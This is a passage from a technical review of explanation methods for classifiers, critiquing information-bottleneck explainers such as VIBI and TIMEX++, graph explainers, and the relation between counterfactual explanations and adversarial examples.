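Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) introduced VIBI in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*. VIBI adds a compactness term to L2X and explains an existing model using only that model's inputs and outputs. The explainer selects k chunks of the input, such as words or small squares of pixels, and a jointly trained predictor, the approximator, learns to reproduce the model's output from them. This joint training allows signalling, as it does in L2X.

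The user chooses k, so the size of the explanation does not depend on the KL penalty. Paranjape and colleagues criticise VIBI for offering no control over size and no guarantee that the explanation is smaller than the input. But in the published design, setting k below the number of chunks provides both the control and the guarantee.

The penalty's contribution is less clear. Bang and colleagues justify it by showing that I(X;X') is at most I(X;M) plus a constant, which the 2019 version of their paper identifies as H(X), the entropy of the whole input. But for discrete inputs, I(X;X') cannot exceed H(X), so the bound holds for every mask, and lowering I(X;M) need not lower I(X;X').

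The VIBI paper illustrates the intended benefit with a film review in which "great" appears many times. It argues that the explanation "great, great" has more mutual information with the review than "great, thought-provoking", so the objective should prefer the second. But repeating a word usually adds little information, so the compactness term alone would tend to prefer "great, great". The informativeness term instead favours a second word that adds new evidence about the sentiment. In any case, VIBI's computed penalty depends only on the selection probabilities and ignores whether words are repeated.

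Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, which was 87% accurate, and a classifier for handwritten digits, which was 97% accurate. They measured how often the approximator matched the model's output, first with the relaxed mask and then with a hard one:

| Input and selection | L2X, relaxed | L2X, hard | VIBI, relaxed | VIBI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reviews, 5 words | 73.8% | 63.8% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
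| reviews, 3 groups of 5 words | 83.3% | 69.4% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| digits, 4 squares | 95.3% | 65.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| digits, 6 squares | 95.7% | 51.1% | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| digits, 10 squares | 96.5% | 83.5% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

The drop from relaxed to hard masks suggests that both approximators relied on traces of features that the mask was supposed to remove. VIBI's drop was usually smaller, which Bang and colleagues attribute to the compactness term. But VIBI did worse with six squares than with four. The figures are also the best of three runs.

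They also asked people to guess the classifier's output from five selected words. The guesses were right 44.7% of the time with VIBI, compared with 35.6% for L2X and 33.8% for LIME. Participants could answer positive, negative or neutral, but the classifier never outputs neutral, so guessing at random between positive and negative would be right about 50% of the time. VIBI's words therefore conveyed the output better than those chosen by the other two methods, but still not well. For digits, graduate students rated VIBI's explanations 3.5 out of 5, almost the same as a simple gradient map (3.4).

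In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), other researchers ran VIBI on film reviews and got a faithfulness score of around 56%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7, or β from 0.1 to 0.3, changed the score by at most about one percentage point.

*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) reports that VIBI selects features that are as good or better when it trains on the correct labels instead of the model's outputs, and concludes that imitating the model may be unnecessary. That may be true if the goal is to explain the task, but explaining the model still requires imitating it. The result is also unsurprising for an accurate model. The sentiment classifier agrees with the correct label on 87% of reviews, so the two kinds of training differ only on the other 13%, where someone would most want to know what the model used.

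Bang and colleagues also propose using explanations to decide when to trust a prediction. Their third model predicts whether an immune-cell receptor will bind to a fragment of a tumour protein. It found 79% of the binding pairs in the database used to build it but 40% in another. In the second database, the model gave higher scores to receptors whose explanations highlighted the same amino acids, in the same positions, as the explanation for a known receptor for that fragment. They suggest accepting a positive prediction when the explanations match. But the pairs from the second database all bind, so this test cannot measure how often the rule would lead to accepting a false positive.

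### Models that select their own evidence

Paranjape and colleagues use the penalty to train a new model that explains itself. One network selects sentences from a text, called a rationale, and a second network predicts the label from the rationale alone. The rationale is more closely linked to the prediction than an explanation from VIBI is, because the predictor is the model being explained rather than an imitation of it. However, the first network still reads the whole text, so signalling remains possible. Such a model also cannot explain an already trained classifier.

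If human annotators mark 10% of a text as relevant, the prior keep-rate r can be set to 0.1. At test time, the model keeps the 10% of sentences with the highest probabilities, so the rationale is always short and each sentence is either kept or dropped, even if the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1.

They compared the penalty with a simpler one that charges for length only when the rationale exceeds the target. The tasks included checking claims (FEVER), answering questions (MultiRC and BoolQ), classifying film reviews and interpreting medical trials. The table gives F1 scores for the predictions and for the overlap between the rationales and the passages that people chose:

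| Task | Prediction, full text | Prediction, length penalty | Prediction, KL penalty | Overlap, length penalty | Overlap, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| film reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| medical trials | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

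The KL penalty did better on every task, but it always scored lower than a model that read the full text. The overlap scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The KL penalty also kept rationales close to the target length. Across the five tasks, the sampled masks kept an average share of sentences within 0.02 of the target, r. With the length penalty, the average share fell as low as 0.04 on BoolQ, where the target was 0.20. The KL penalty prevents this because it grows as the share moves away from the target in either direction.

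However, an explainer could match the target on average without selecting well. It could ignore the text, give every sentence a probability of r, and incur no penalty. Paranjape and colleagues argue that their explainer adapts to each text, because the number of selected sentences varied more than with the length penalty. Random sampling could produce the same pattern. If a text has ten sentences and each has a 20% chance of selection, the count has a variance of 1.6 without any adaptation, and the variances they report range from 1.24 to 3.02. The better predictions are stronger evidence that the selection is useful.

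Some rationales make the model's errors easy to understand. The model labelled a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive, and its rationale included praise for the original film. It also accepted the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking, apparently because the source text mentioned forced labour.

When a quarter of the training examples had human-marked rationales, the prediction score on FEVER rose to 88.8 and the overlap to 66.6. That version replaces the KL penalty with a loss for disagreeing with the annotators, so the improvement is not evidence for the bottleneck.

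### When the noise is intended

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which Miao, Liu and Li introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022), applies the same penalty to graphs such as molecules. It gives each edge a probability of being kept, and also trains its own predictor on graphs with edges removed at random.

GSAT restricts information by removing edges at random, so it makes sense for its penalty to favor uncertainty. At r = 0.5, an edge the predictor doesn't need can stay at probability 0.5 without penalty. Randomly removing an edge the predictor relies on causes errors, so training tends to raise that edge's probability. The explanation is the set of edges whose probabilities rise above the background, so the others don't need to reach zero.

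Liu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the choice of r is stable, and they adopt 0.5. But TIMEX++ explains a fixed classifier that was not trained to handle random gaps, and its stated aim is a small, nearly deterministic mask, so a value of r that suits GSAT may not suit TIMEX++.

Random removal is also a weak restriction when several features carry the same evidence. A mask that shows a fair yes-or-no feature half the time, and marks it as hidden otherwise, still transmits half a bit on average and incurs no penalty when r = 0.5. If ten features carry the same clue, at least one of them is visible 99.9% of the time. The predictor can then almost always use the clue while all ten probabilities stay at 0.5, and the explanation would rank none of the ten above an irrelevant feature.

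## Generating realistic inputs that carry the explanation

In TIMEX++, Liu and colleagues put a second network, the generator, between the mask and the classifier so that the classifier never receives a series with gaps. The generator outputs a complete series that should look like the training data and still contain the kept features. If it does this without adding its own evidence for the prediction, the classifier's output on the new series is a better test of those features than its output on a series full of zeros or noise.

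### One training step

For each series X in the training data, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. The mask network outputs its probabilities, and a random draw turns them into a mask M.
2. A reference series keeps X wherever M is 1 and has the usual Gaussian padding everywhere else.
3. The generator receives X and M and outputs a new series X̃ of the same size.
4. The original classifier f labels both X and X̃.
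5. Gradient descent adjusts the mask network and the generator together, leaving f unchanged.

With β as the price of information and γ as the weight on keeping generated inputs close to the data, the loss is

L = L_LC + β L_M + γ (L_KL + L_dr)

- L_LC is label consistency, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between f(X) and f(X̃). It ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats.
- L_M is the KL cost of the mask plus the penalty on jumps between neighbouring probabilities.
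- L_KL compares the distribution of the generated series with that of the original data.
- L_dr is the average squared difference between the generated series and the reference.

Liu and colleagues set γ to 1 in every experiment. Explaining a new series requires only the mask network, so the generator matters only through its effect on the masks.

The TIMEX++ paper presents its method as one for black-box classifiers because, unlike TIMEX, it does not copy the classifier. But step 5 requires the gradient of f's output with respect to its input, which a service that returns only predictions does not provide.

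The distribution term is less clearly defined. The 2024 paper writes it as KL(data ‖ generated), which mainly penalises a generator for missing kinds of series that occur in the data. If half the generated series matched the data exactly and the other half looked like nothing in it, this divergence would be only 1 bit, whereas KL(generated ‖ data) would be infinite. Zheng and colleagues use KL(generated ‖ data) in their 2026 extension, but their description of attribution compares the generated series with the noise-padded references instead of the data. That would pull the generator towards the noise it is supposed to improve on. Both papers print the same attribution results, so it is unclear which version produced them.

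### What the generator can add

The generator receives all of X, including the part that the mask hides, and is trained to produce inputs that the classifier f labels the same way as X. The easiest way to do this is to copy X without using the mask. The copy would be realistic and get the same label whatever the mask kept, so f's output would not help determine which features to keep.

Only L_dr discourages this. The generator cannot see the random noise in the reference, so its best guess at a hidden position is the mean μ. If it outputs x there instead, the expected squared error is

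σ² + (x − μ)²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the price of adding something.

The earlier five-voltage model, which looks for a voltage more than 5 above the average of the rest, shows how strong this restraint is. The mean at every position is again 2, and the trace 2, 9, 6, 2, 2 is abnormal because of the 9. The last column gives the label-consistency loss plus the avoidable part of L_dr, with γ at 1:

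| The mask keeps | Generated series | Tallest minus average of the rest | Output | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 9 | 2, 9, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | abnormal | 0 |
| the 6 | 2, 2, 6, 2, 2 | 4 | normal | 0.69 |
| the 6 | 2, 9, 6, 2, 2 | 6 | abnormal | 9.8 |
| the 6 | 1.8, 1.8, 6.9, 1.8, 1.8 | 5.1 | abnormal | 0.19 |

Restoring the hidden 9 would incur far too large a penalty. Exaggerating the 6 and slightly lowering everything else incurs a small one, and it recovers the label even though the mask hides the voltage that produced it. If the trace had been 2, 2, 6, 2, 2, which the model classifies as normal, the generator could have left the 6 unchanged. The masked input is the same in both cases, so the difference in the output comes from the hidden values, which the generator has access to.

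The mask that keeps the 9 still has the lowest loss, but its advantage falls from 0.69 to 0.19. L_dr also restrains edits less as series get longer, because it is an average over all entries. In a trace with 360 points, raising one voltage by 1 adds less than 0.003 to the loss. L_KL might penalize some of these edits, but small changes like the ones in the last row may not look unusual. The generator is a small network with a single hidden layer, which limits how elaborate its edits can be, but copying or slightly changing an input takes little capacity.

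Signalling becomes possible again if we repair this problem by giving the generator only the mask and the kept values. In the majority example, the fixed classifier cannot use the corner signal, but the generator trains alongside the mask network and can learn to output three 0s for corner A and three 1s for corner B. L_dr would not discourage this if the generator can output only 0s and 1s, since both values are equally far from the features' mean of 0.5. Fixing the classifier therefore prevents signalling only if no trainable network can convert the signal into input the classifier can use.

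Liu and colleagues do not report either of two simple tests that would help show whether a trained generator gives f information about the label that isn't in the kept part of X. The first test gives the generator a random or empty mask and checks whether f still recovers the original label. The second replaces the hidden part of X with values from a different series and checks whether the label still follows the kept part.

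### How well the masks find known patterns

Liu and colleagues compared TIMEX++ with six other explainers on four synthetic datasets, where they know which features determine the class, and on ECGs, with the QRS interval as the right answer. The main score is again AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve:

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | TIMEX | TIMEX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
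| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| ECG | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

TIMEX++ had the highest AUPRC on all five datasets. On separate measures of precision and recall, it scored below another method in three of the eight synthetic comparisons, two of them against TIMEX. The synthetic results are better evidence about the classifier than the ECG result, because its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was at least 0.94 on the synthetic datasets. A classifier that accurate probably relies on the planted patterns, although it may not need every part of each pattern.

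The precision scores also help test the concern that features the model doesn't need would settle at a probability of 0.5. Liu and colleagues average precision over every threshold from 0 to 1. If the irrelevant features had stayed at 0.5, precision would be poor at every threshold below 0.5, and the average could not be much higher than 0.5. The average was 0.88 on SeqComb-MV and 0.73 on ECG, so most irrelevant features must have scored well below 0.5, unless Liu and colleagues rescaled the masks before scoring them.

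The advantage of TIMEX++ over TIMEX depends on the classifier. On ECG, it was 0.19 with a transformer, 0.05 with an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and 0.03 with a convolutional network. With the convolutional network on FreqShapes, Integrated Gradients did better than TIMEX++ (0.991 to 0.913).

On five real-world datasets where the truly important features are unknown, Liu and colleagues removed the 10% of features that each method ranked highest and used AUROC to measure how well the classifier still separated the classes. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means that the method had found more important features. TIMEX++ had the best average rank whether they replaced the removed features with means or zeros. But on Epilepsy, a dataset of brain recordings, its AUROC was 0.845 with means and 0.355 with zeros. Removing evidence should only lower AUROC to about 0.5, so 0.355 suggests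 that the zeros pushed the classifier towards the wrong class.

Some of the figures in that comparison also look like copying errors. The result for Dynamask on Epilepsy is identical, including the spread, to the result for TIMEX++ on Boiler, a dataset of mechanical faults (0.3612 ± 0.0725). TIMEX has the same result on two sensor datasets (0.4646 ± 0.0574).

A case study on flooding in Florida shows how easily a plausible explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. The classifier received a week of hourly readings for 13 features, including water levels, rainfall and the positions of gates and pumps. Liu and colleagues were pleased that TIMEX++ highlighted heavy rain and open gates as well as high water, since all of these contribute to floods. But they labelled a week as a flood if the water at one station, S1, passed a threshold at any point that week. The level at S1 is one of the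 13 features, so the label can be determined without rain or gates. The classifier may still have used them, but their importance to real floods is not evidence that it did.

In the same study, the classifier achieved a higher F1 score on the series generated by TIMEX++ than on those from TIMEX. This is only weak evidence that the masks are good, because the generator receives the whole input and is trained to reproduce the classifier's output.

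### How close the generated series are to the data

Liu and colleagues measured realism in three ways. They fitted a smooth density to the original data and calculated the log-likelihood of each new series under it, so higher is better. They also calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of series and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another distance between distributions. Lower is better for both. The table compares ordinary noise padding with the generator:

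| Dataset | Log-likelihood, noise | Log-likelihood, generator | KL, noise | KL, generator | MMD, noise | MMD, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | −53.9 | −28.8 | 0.289 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | −100.0 | −57.9 | 0.498 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | −260.2 | −191.3 | 0.721 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| LowVar | −474.5 | −426.4 | 0.976 | 0.538 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

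The generator did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is MMD on SeqComb-UV, where plain noise was about nine times closer to the data. This result, from Zheng and colleagues' own table, contradicts their claim that the generated series have significantly lower MMD than conventional masking.

The likelihood scores are hard to interpret because a flat series can score higher than a realistic one. If a series consists of 50 independent standard Gaussian values, a flat line at the mean has a log-likelihood 25 nats higher than a typical series, even though no real series is flat. Filling the gaps with zeros also gave a better likelihood than filling them with noise on all four datasets. The right comparison would be with real series held out when fitting the density, but neither paper reports their scores.

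A lack of variety in the generated inputs could also explain the exception. L_dr draws hidden positions towards their means, which reduces variety and can raise MMD. On SeqComb-UV, the generator's MMD was 0.078, between 0.111 for filling with means and 0.009 for noise, as would happen if the generator partly averaged the hidden values. On LowVar, filling with means was nearly as good as the generator on all three measures.

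None of these distances can detect a generator that ignores the mask and returns the original series every time, because its output would match the data perfectly.

### What happens without each term

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained again. These are the AUPRC scores, with TIMEX for comparison:

| Version | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
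|---|---|---|---|
| full TIMEX++ | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| without the distribution term, L_KL | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| without the distance to the reference, L_dr | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| without label consistency, L_LC | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
| TIMEX | 0.832 | 0.688 | 0.472 |

L_KL, the term meant to make TIMEX++'s generated inputs realistic, contributes little to two of the three scores, although Liu and colleagues present realism as a central advantage of the method. Removing the term eliminates the whole lead over TIMEX on FreqShapes, but only about 15% of it on SeqComb-MV and 10% on ECG. Either the generated series stay fairly realistic without L_KL, or good masks don't depend much on realism. Measuring the distances from the data again without the term would show which is true.

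Removing L_dr ruins the masks on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues say this is because the generator no longer has a reference explanation to guide it. The result would also be expected if the generator could copy the hidden features, because every mask would then score well on label consistency. Recall, which is the average mask value over the features that matter, fits this second explanation on two of the datasets. Without L_dr, it rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on SeqComb-MV and from 0.46 to 0.63 on ECG, while precision collapsed, apparently because the masks also had high values on most of the other features.

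L_dr is therefore essential, but this experiment compares only weights of 1 and 0, so it cannot show that a weight of 1 prevents all cheating. Training with several weights, and testing the generator with random masks each time, would show how much leakage remains.

### Finding the heartbeat without the classifier

Label consistency is the only term in the loss that involves the classifier. Without it, TIMEX++ learns its masks from the data alone, so they cannot explain what any particular model does. On the two synthetic datasets, the masks became almost useless. On ECG, they still scored 0.621, well above the 0.472 for TIMEX, the best competing method. Removing the penalty on jumps in the mask lowered the ECG score slightly more, to 0.607.

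The remaining terms suggest how this could happen. Each hidden position adds an unavoidable error σ² that matches the variance of the data there, so keeping the positions where the data vary most reduces L_dr the most. If the heartbeats are roughly aligned, those positions are probably around the tall central spike in the QRS interval. The penalty on jumps is then smaller for one continuous stretch than for scattered points. This is only a hypothesis, but a simple baseline could test it by ranking time steps by their variance across the dataset, without training an explainer.

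TIMEX++ scored similarly on ECG with all three classifiers, at 0.660 with the transformer, 0.651 with the LSTM and 0.673 with the convolutional network. Perhaps all three rely on the QRS interval to a similar extent, but masks that hardly depended on the classifier would also produce similar scores.

This ablation makes the ECG score even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because at most 0.039 of the 0.660 depends on using the classifier. We can therefore infer very little from the large lead over TIMEX on ECG about which method better explains the classifier. The synthetic datasets do not have this problem, since the masks there fail without the classifier.

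Zheng and colleagues reprint these attribution results, so their paper does not provide an independent test. Two rival explainers, *CoLaX* (2026) and *TimeSAE* (2026), now use TIMEX++ as a baseline. The evaluation in *CoLaX* removes the regions that an explainer ranks as unimportant and favours explainers for which the classifier's performance drops slowly, so it depends on how the classifier responds to altered inputs. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that TIMEX++ was designed for densely and regularly sampled series, and that some baseline methods need adapting before they can handle clinical records stored as separate events.

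### Completing a graph instead of a series

The same problem is more extreme when explaining graph classifiers. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the average graph has about 61 edges, but the NO₂ group that can make a molecule mutagenic has only two. A classifier trained on whole molecules has never been trained on such a fragment alone.

*MixupExplainer* (2023) completes the fragment with part of another molecule. It picks a second graph at random, takes the part that should not affect the label, and connects it to the explanation. Because there is no trained generator that could restore the features the explainer left out, those features stay out of the input. However, if the explainer wrongly marks part of the second graph as irrelevant, the input can include evidence for that graph's label.

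The drawback is that the explanation may not fit the background it is combined with. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* objects that this approach assumes the explanation and the rest of the graph are independent, which is often false in real data. In the heartbeat example, this would be like putting the spike from one person's trace into the background of someone else's. Preserving the relationship between the explanation and the background requires some information about the original background, but that information may include evidence the explanation omitted.

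ProxyExplainer, the alternative in that paper, builds a proxy graph from the original molecule. One network reconstructs the explanation, while another compresses the rest of the graph, adds random noise and reconstructs it from the noisy version. The classifier then labels the combined graph. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to reproduce the original graph, and the explainer, which learns to choose edges that preserve the label while keeping the mask penalty low.

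Because of this separation, the generator's training objective, unlike the one in TIMEX++, does not reward making the classifier output a particular label, so it does not directly encourage the generator to learn a code or exaggerate evidence. But the objective does reward restoring the original, and the generator's two networks together receive the entire graph. A perfect generator would return the original molecule no matter how the explainer divided it, so every explanation would appear to preserve the label.

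The noise prevents this. As in IBA, features inside the explanation pass through without noise, while the rest lose detail. One weight controls how strongly training pushes the compressed background towards pure noise. ProxyExplainer consistently beat MixupExplainer on four datasets when this weight was between 0.25 and 1, although the experiments tested weights as low as 0.01. This is consistent with too little noise letting evidence leak through the background, but comparing the labels of proxy graphs under random explanations would test that more directly.

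The table shows each method's AUROC for ranking the edges known to matter. It also shows the distance between the original molecules and either the correct explanations or the proxy graphs, calculated as the sum of MMD scores for three properties of the graphs' structure.

| Dataset | AUROC, MixupExplainer | AUROC, ProxyExplainer | Distance, correct explanations | Distance, proxy graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
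| MUTAG | 0.863 | 0.977 | 1.032 | 0.317 |
| Benzene | 0.611 | 0.845 | 1.147 | 0.341 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.811 | 0.934 | 1.479 | 0.237 |

The correct explanations are much further from the data than the proxy graphs are. An explainer that tested fragments directly on the classifier could therefore reject a correct explanation because it is unlike the data. ProxyExplainer also had the highest AUROC on the other three datasets in the comparison.

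ProxyExplainer's advantage nearly disappears on a faithfulness measure designed to handle unfamiliar graphs. On MUTAG, the score for removing important edges, where higher is better, was 0.040 for ProxyExplainer and 0.037 (with a spread of 0.006) for *MixupExplainer*. The score for removing unimportant edges, where lower is better, was 0.145 for ProxyExplainer and 0.146 for *MixupExplainer*. ProxyExplainer was much better at finding the chemical groups that people expect to matter, but these scores are little evidence that it was better at finding what the classifier used.

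## Counterfactuals confined to the features that matter

The generator in TIMEX++ learns to make inputs that keep the model's label. In their 2026 extension, Zheng and colleagues train another generator to make inputs that change the label, so the method searches for counterfactuals. They let this generator change only the features inside a mask, because an unrestricted search often finds faint noise that flips the label but means nothing to a reader.

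### Why the nearest counterfactual can be noise

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed holds the model fixed and looks for the closest input with the desired output. Attackers solve the same problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. DeepFool, a well-known method for making them, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both tasks as a single problem:

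minimise d(X, X'') subject to f(X'') = Y'', where Y'' ≠ f(X)

A linear model is the easiest place to see what this search returns. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features by 0.1 and adds up the results, and the label changes if the total rises by 2. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 across the data. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the smallest change that does the job, measured by Euclidean length:

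δ = (m / ‖w‖²) w

Here m is the shift the model needs, w is the list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, which is 10 in this case. Every feature therefore moves by 0.02. If the search may change only some of the features, the same formula applies to the weights of those features:

| Features that may change | Change in each | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
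| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The change in the top row is the smallest in Euclidean distance. It moves no feature by more than a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice in an ECG or a photograph. Confining the search to ten features makes the change visible, but also ten times as large by that measure.

The sum of absolute changes, which Wachter and colleagues recommend, is the same in every row. If one feature had a weight of 0.11 instead of 0.1, minimizing this distance would move only that feature, by 18 standard deviations. The counterfactual would be short and easy to read, but no real input would look like it.

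Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, for a linear model and squared distance, Wachter and colleagues' search can return exactly the same input as either of two standard attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. The weight on distance that Pawelczyk and colleagues give for exact agreement seems to be a mistake, since in this example it would raise the total by only 1.8. The search reaches 2 only as that weight goes to zero, and in that limit the counterfactual does coincide with both attacks. Wachter and colleagues approach this limit by repeatedly raising the weight on the prediction.

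The resemblance extends beyond linear models and images to the kinds of decisions for which people want counterfactuals. Using a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared how much each method changed each feature. The rank correlation with Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals was 0.97 for DeepFool and 0.93 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where 1 means the same ranking.

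### Is there a difference?

Wachter and colleagues see two differences between their counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Attacks generally use distance measures that spread small changes over many features. They also tend to produce images that lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe a world that is *possible* as well as close.

Experiments by Wachter and colleagues show that a search for counterfactuals can easily produce impossible inputs, even with three features. They predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data record as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the search changed a student's race to 0.3 or −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each change by the feature's usual spread brought the grades back to normal values. They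 don't claim that this is enough for images, where they say counterfactuals need further research before anyone can rely on them.

Browne and Swift reject both differences. Other researchers have made classifiers fail by changing a single pixel, so a change can be sparse and visible and still be adversarial. Adversarial images also still work after someone prints and photographs them, so it is hard to call them impossible. Browne and Swift think the real difference is in what the features mean. People understand income and can judge whether it should matter, so "Your income was too low" works as an explanation. The redness of one pixel does not, although the mathematics is the same. By this standard, a single voltage in an ECG is much closer to a pixel than to an income.

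Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are formally different. A model must get an adversarial example wrong, but it can get a counterfactual right or wrong. He imagines a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. If someone alters a 3 until this classifier calls it a 9, the picture really is a 9. Counterfactuals therefore exist for this classifier, but adversarial examples do not.

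He also notes, as a smaller difference, that closeness matters more for counterfactuals than for attacks. An attack still works if it changes more than it needs to. But if a counterfactual for a loan decision changes the applicant's gender along with her income, and only the income mattered, she may conclude that the bank discriminates.

I find Freiesleben's argument convincing about the concepts, but it helps little with the search, which has access only to the model's label, not the true one. Sometimes there is no true label. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, no fact outside the decision can show that the model was mistaken.

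An adversarial example also gives accurate information about the model. The added noise would have changed the label, so the model really is sensitive to it. If the aim is to explain the model rather than the task, a method that suppresses such noise makes explanations easier to read but may hide a weakness that the model's owner would want to know about.

### Noise, copies and bigger smiles

Like adding noise, returning an existing example of the target class can meet the search criteria without explaining much. For example, replacing a patient's normal heartbeat with someone else's abnormal one is certain to change the label if the model classifies the second trace as abnormal, and the result is realistic. But the whole trace has changed, so the reader can't tell which differences mattered.

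In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues call a counterfactual "trivial" if it changes the very attribute the model classifies. If a smile detector misses a smile, making the smile bigger will probably fix the error. That change doesn't help a developer understand why the error happened, but removing the person's sunglasses from the picture might.

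Whether a bigger smile is trivial depends on what the reader wants to know. A counterfactual that changes only the mouth is useful to someone who suspects that the detector relies on hair colour. It may be the correct explanation of a model that works as intended, whereas noise and copies are uninformative for nearly every purpose.

The usual scores don't reliably separate these cases. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested common measures on images and found that several gave good scores to tiny, adversarial-looking changes. Distance measures do this by design. Even the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by their statistics in a hidden layer of a neural network, could give such changes a good score. They also note that a generator could do well on it by producing realistic images unrelated to the inputs.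 A method that copied examples of the target class would score well for the same reason.

They propose training a second classifier, called the oracle, and counting how often it gives the counterfactual the same label as the model does. Noise that exploits one model's weaknesses should often fail to change another's prediction. Where the data have several labels per image, they also use a separate classifier for each label and measure how much its predictions change. For example, adding makeup to a face should change the prediction for "wearing lipstick" but not the one for "smiling".

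Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might fool the oracle too. The oracle can also reject a correct counterfactual, and this mistake matters more when the goal is to explain a particular model. The classifier that had learned to associate one hospital's drifting baseline with illness would have a correct counterfactual in which only the baseline changes. An oracle that had not learned this association would disagree with the model's new label, so the counterfactual would score lower because it revealed the model's flaw.

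### Searching a generative model's latent space

Before anyone confined counterfactuals with an information bottleneck, a common remedy for noise was to search somewhere other than the input. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder D that turns such a list back into an image. The search looks for a change e to the list, and the counterfactual is

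X'' = D(z + e)

A small change to z should give a slightly different face instead of the same face with noise on it, because the decoder has learned to generate faces.

DiVE, by Rodríguez and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its loss favours the desired output and penalises differences from the original image. It also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to z, so that few of z's entries change. Another term penalises similarity between the counterfactuals, so that one might change the hair and another the glasses.

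To avoid counterfactuals with bigger smiles, DiVE estimates how strongly each number in z affects the classifier, using the average squared slope of the label's log-probability. It then keeps the most influential numbers fixed, assuming that they describe the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. Another version groups numbers that jointly affect the classifier and gives each explanation its own group by multiplying e by a mask of zeros and ones.

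This is almost the reverse of confining changes to the features that matter. It suits a developer who assumes the classifier mostly works and wants to find its side effects. But if the classifier relied mainly on hair colour, the most influential numbers would describe hair colour, and freezing them would hide the bias. The version with groups is safer here if one of its explanations covers the influential group.

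Searching z makes the results look more natural, but it doesn't distinguish counterfactuals from attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with an attack that makes "natural" adversarial examples. Both methods search a generative model. If they use the same one and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, their objectives are identical. For neural networks on two datasets, the rank correlations between the two methods' changes were 1.00 and 0.98.

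The decoder also limits what the search can find. If a classifier responds to a detail that the decoder cannot reproduce, such as a slight drift in the baseline of an ECG, no change to z will reveal it.

### Multiplying the change by a mask

Zheng and colleagues search in the input itself. A mask network marks some features with ones, and a generator that receives the input and the mask proposes a change E for every feature. The counterfactual is

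X'' = X + M ⊙ E

where features outside the mask keep their original values exactly. The loss has the same form as for attribution, with one new term, L_bg:

L = L_LC + β L_M + γ (L_KL + L_bg)

The label-consistency term now compares the model's output on X'' with the target label Y'' instead of the original label. L_M is the same price on the mask, with the lower keep-rate of 0.1. L_KL compares the counterfactuals as a group with the training data. The new term is a background penalty:

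L_bg = average of [(1 − M) ⊙ (X'' − X)]²

With a binary mask, this penalty has no effect on E, because M ⊙ E is already zero outside the mask and 1 − M is zero inside it. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless call the penalty a "hard causal anchor" and credit it with preventing adversarial noise.

The penalty does have something to act on during training, because the generated input then includes one more ingredient:

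X'' = X + M ⊙ E + N

N is a variation that another small network derives from a real example of the target class. The penalty reduces how much N spreads outside the mask. After training, the method drops N, and only the multiplication by M does the confining.

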